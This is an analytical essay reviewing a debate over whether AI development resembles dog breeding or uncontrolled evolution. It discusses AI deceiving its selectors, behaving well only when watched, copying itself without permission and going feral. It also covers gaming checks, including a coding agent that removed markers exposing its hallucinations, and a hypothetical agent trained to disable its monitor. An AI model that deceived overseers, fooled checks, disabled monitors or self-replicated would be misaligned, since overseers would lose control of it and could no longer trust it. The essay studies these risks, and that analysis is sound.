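Boudry replied in a long essay and then in a shorter commentary in PNAS. Both sides agree that blind evolution of AI systems would be dangerous, but they disagree mainly about how close current AI development is to it. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes several of the other side's objections to the comparison with domestication and answers each one.

One objection is that nobody controls AI centrally. Anyone can download an open model and modify it cheaply, so users, hobbyists and competitors all help decide what spreads. Müller and colleagues think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding, as when thousands of people created medieval crop varieties without a central plan. Dogs evolved in many directions because breeders wanted different things, so having many selectors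 could make it less likely that AI systems all become selfish.

Müller and colleagues add that a company may select for docility, but the platforms and criminals who later use its systems may select for addictiveness or for skill at evading filters. Boudry accepts that this could do harm, but blames the people who choose those traits, as one would blame a tobacco company for making cigarettes addictive. This is a good reply to the claim that selection is blind, but it is less reassuring about the outcome, since criminals who deliberately select for software that evades detection will still get it.

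A second dispute is about judging systems by their behaviour alone. In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argued that even careful breeding can go wrong, because people can't understand complex systems well enough to judge them except by their behaviour, and tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have about a 90% chance of finding no failures. At a million uses a day, the system would fail about ten times daily.

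In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders judged dogs this way for thousands of years. That shows the method is normal, but not that it catches rare failures. The comparison also assumes that the animal behaves much the same whether or not the breeder is watching. Hendrycks gives examples where this isn't true. Volkswagen's cars ran more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road. Human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, partly because people can limit their aggression to times when they expect to get away with it. Selection acts on behavior the selector can see, so it has little effect on a tendency that appears only when the selector isn't watching.

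The sides also disagree about whether selecting AI for intelligence makes it harder to control. Researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research say that breeders select animals for traits, such as milk yield, that don't affect whether people can control the animals' reproduction. Developers, however, select AI for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people and escape. Boudry points to chess programs, which have far surpassed the best human players without becoming any harder to control.

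Neither chess programs nor dog breeding settles the dispute. Chess programs model only the board, so getting better at chess doesn't make them better at predicting or deceiving people. But breeders often selected for controllability too, which is how they got meek dogs, and developers could do the same by rejecting any system that is more capable but less obedient. The outcome depends on how often ability and disobedience occur together and on whether developers can detect disobedience before they copy the system, neither of which either side measures.

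Müller and colleagues argue that language models already deceive people, which makes it harder for selectors to tell which models are safe. Boudry thinks the models are mostly continuing a story, since a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say. He adds that laboratories retrain models that behave this way, so deceptive behaviour should make a model less likely to spread. The July reply holds that deception gives a system leverage over people whatever its origin, and that this leverage might help the system gain the ability to copy itself with variations and so start an ecosystem scenario.

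Boudry replies that real deception has to serve an interest. A moth with false markings does not know what it is doing, but its genes spread because the markings fool predators. He argues that a deployed language model's future spread does not depend at all on whether it deceives anyone. That seems too strong. As Hendrycks observes, training that rewards answers people believe to be right can favour a false answer that matches their mistakes, and customers may adopt a system because it only appears useful. In those cases successful deception does affect which behaviour or system spreads, though giving a false answer that pleases a customer is very different from planning to escape.

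The last dispute is about how near the ecosystem scenario is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission. They agree that evolution didn't produce this ability, but think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Their April paper had asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment", a reference to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, while people have always controlled the reproduction of AI systems. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that stricter regulation could have constrained the known routes by which new diseases reach people. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped all those routes in advance.

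A reader commenting on Boudry's first essay makes a related point. Feral dogs differ from wolves because their ancestors were domesticated. They still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. AI systems that escaped would likewise start with the traits developers had selected for. How long those traits lasted would depend on whether they helped or hindered copying, and on how quickly the systems changed.

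Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, but expects a long contest rather than a catastrophe. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without either side winning permanently, and parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. He expects obedient AI systems to help hunt feral ones. But parasites depend on their hosts, whereas an AI system that could run its own power stations and factories might not need people, which weakens the comparison.

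Müller and colleagues want regulation now because the worst case could be the collapse of society. Boudry replies that excessive caution also harms people, and blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of premature deaths from air pollution. He still supports their proposal to ban the release of self-copying AI agents.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest a way to make the dispute more concrete. They propose checking each AI deployment for five properties:

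- It can create new instances of itself without people.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- It has ways of changing these, such as rewriting its code or merging models.
- Something favours some versions over others, such as rewards, market success or evading removal.
- It has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers.

By this list, the Darwin Gödel Machine had inheritance, variation and selection, but not free access to the outside world or control over its own copying. Müller and colleagues described it as moving towards an ecosystem, while Boudry considered it ordinary breeding because people had chosen the benchmarks. Both sides could measure the listed properties, although Rana and Singh don't say how much of each would be too much.

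### What machine learning selects

*Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) gives another reason why the comparison with organisms might fail. An animal has to stay alive long enough to reproduce, so every ability it evolves has to be compatible with survival. In machine learning, training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its errors on a task, while researchers separately choose between designs, training methods and datasets. Neither process selects whole systems for their ability to survive.

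Failure also differs, because training uses a model's mistakes to adjust its parameters, while an animal that dies without offspring contributes nothing to later generations. In AI, it is often hard to identify an individual that persists. A single product may combine dozens of models that start up for one task and then stop. Many copies of a system can pool what they learn, so knowledge carries over even if every copy is later switched off.

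Like Boudry and Friederich, Drexler compares AI systems to domestic animals, but he thinks selection for pleasing people could itself end in catastrophe. Companies selected social media algorithms to hold people's attention, and the algorithms have caused addiction and polarisation by doing so. Language models also learn from the writing of people who want power and fear death, and can reproduce those patterns. Training that rewards actions in an environment could produce self-preserving behaviour too. Drexler calls such cases "contingent agency", because they depend on particular conditions that developers can change.

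His argument works well against the idea that every capable system must have a drive to survive, but less well against control-seeking outcomes that help with a task. Suppose developers train an agent on jobs that take several hours, and a monitoring program interrupts a tenth of its attempts. If interrupted attempts earn no reward and the agent can disable the monitor, training will reinforce whatever parameters lead it to do so. The developers selected only for finished jobs, and no system had to survive from one attempt to the next. They could prevent this by putting the monitor out of reach or heavily penalizing the agent for touching it, so the outcome is still contingent in Drexler's sense.

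### Whether search itself explains anything

Boudry writes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), the public version of his argument, that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Müller and colleagues disagree with him about the danger, but their distinction between breeders and ecosystems rests on the same two factors. This counts against the strongest form of the claim that search itself produces power-seeking. If selection produces obedient dogs under one criterion and rabies under another, we can infer very little about whether something will seek control from the fact that it was selected.

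The best argument that search still matters starts from the fact that a selector can only keep or discard candidates according to some check, such as a benchmark, a customer's opinion or an inspection. Under almost any criterion, a candidate can do well either by having the quality the selector wants or by influencing the check, so an imperfect check rewards interference even if nobody intended it to.

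The amount of search also matters, even when the criterion and the source of candidates stay the same. Suppose one candidate in ten million contains a way to fool a particular check. A search that tries 1,000 candidates has a 0.01% chance of finding one, and a search that tries ten million has a 63% chance. The trick gains nothing if honest solutions already earn full marks, but on a difficult task it may easily outscore the best honest attempt. This fits several cases that had quite different criteria. Ofria's programs hid their copying speed, a EURISKO heuristic took credit for other heuristics' discoveries, and a coding agent removed the markers that would have exposed its hallucinations.

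Search may also accumulate traits that many different criteria reward, just as varied training can favour a general strategy over tricks that each work in one environment. Boudry argued that a variety of breeders makes convergence less likely, but this is true of dogs partly because breeders keep the breeds apart. AI developers borrow from one another, as he and Friederich themselves emphasise, so a design that succeeds in one market soon has to compete in others. A trait that helps a little in every market can then outlast one that helps a lot in a single market but does slight harm elsewhere. This borrowing makes AI development less like evolution in nature, but it could make convergence more likely.

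Both arguments depend heavily on the environment, including whether candidates can affect the check at all. Even where they can, fooling the check may be much easier than taking control of it. The trait rewarded across many markets could be skill at gaining resources, but it could just as well be obedience, since nearly every customer wants a system that follows instructions.
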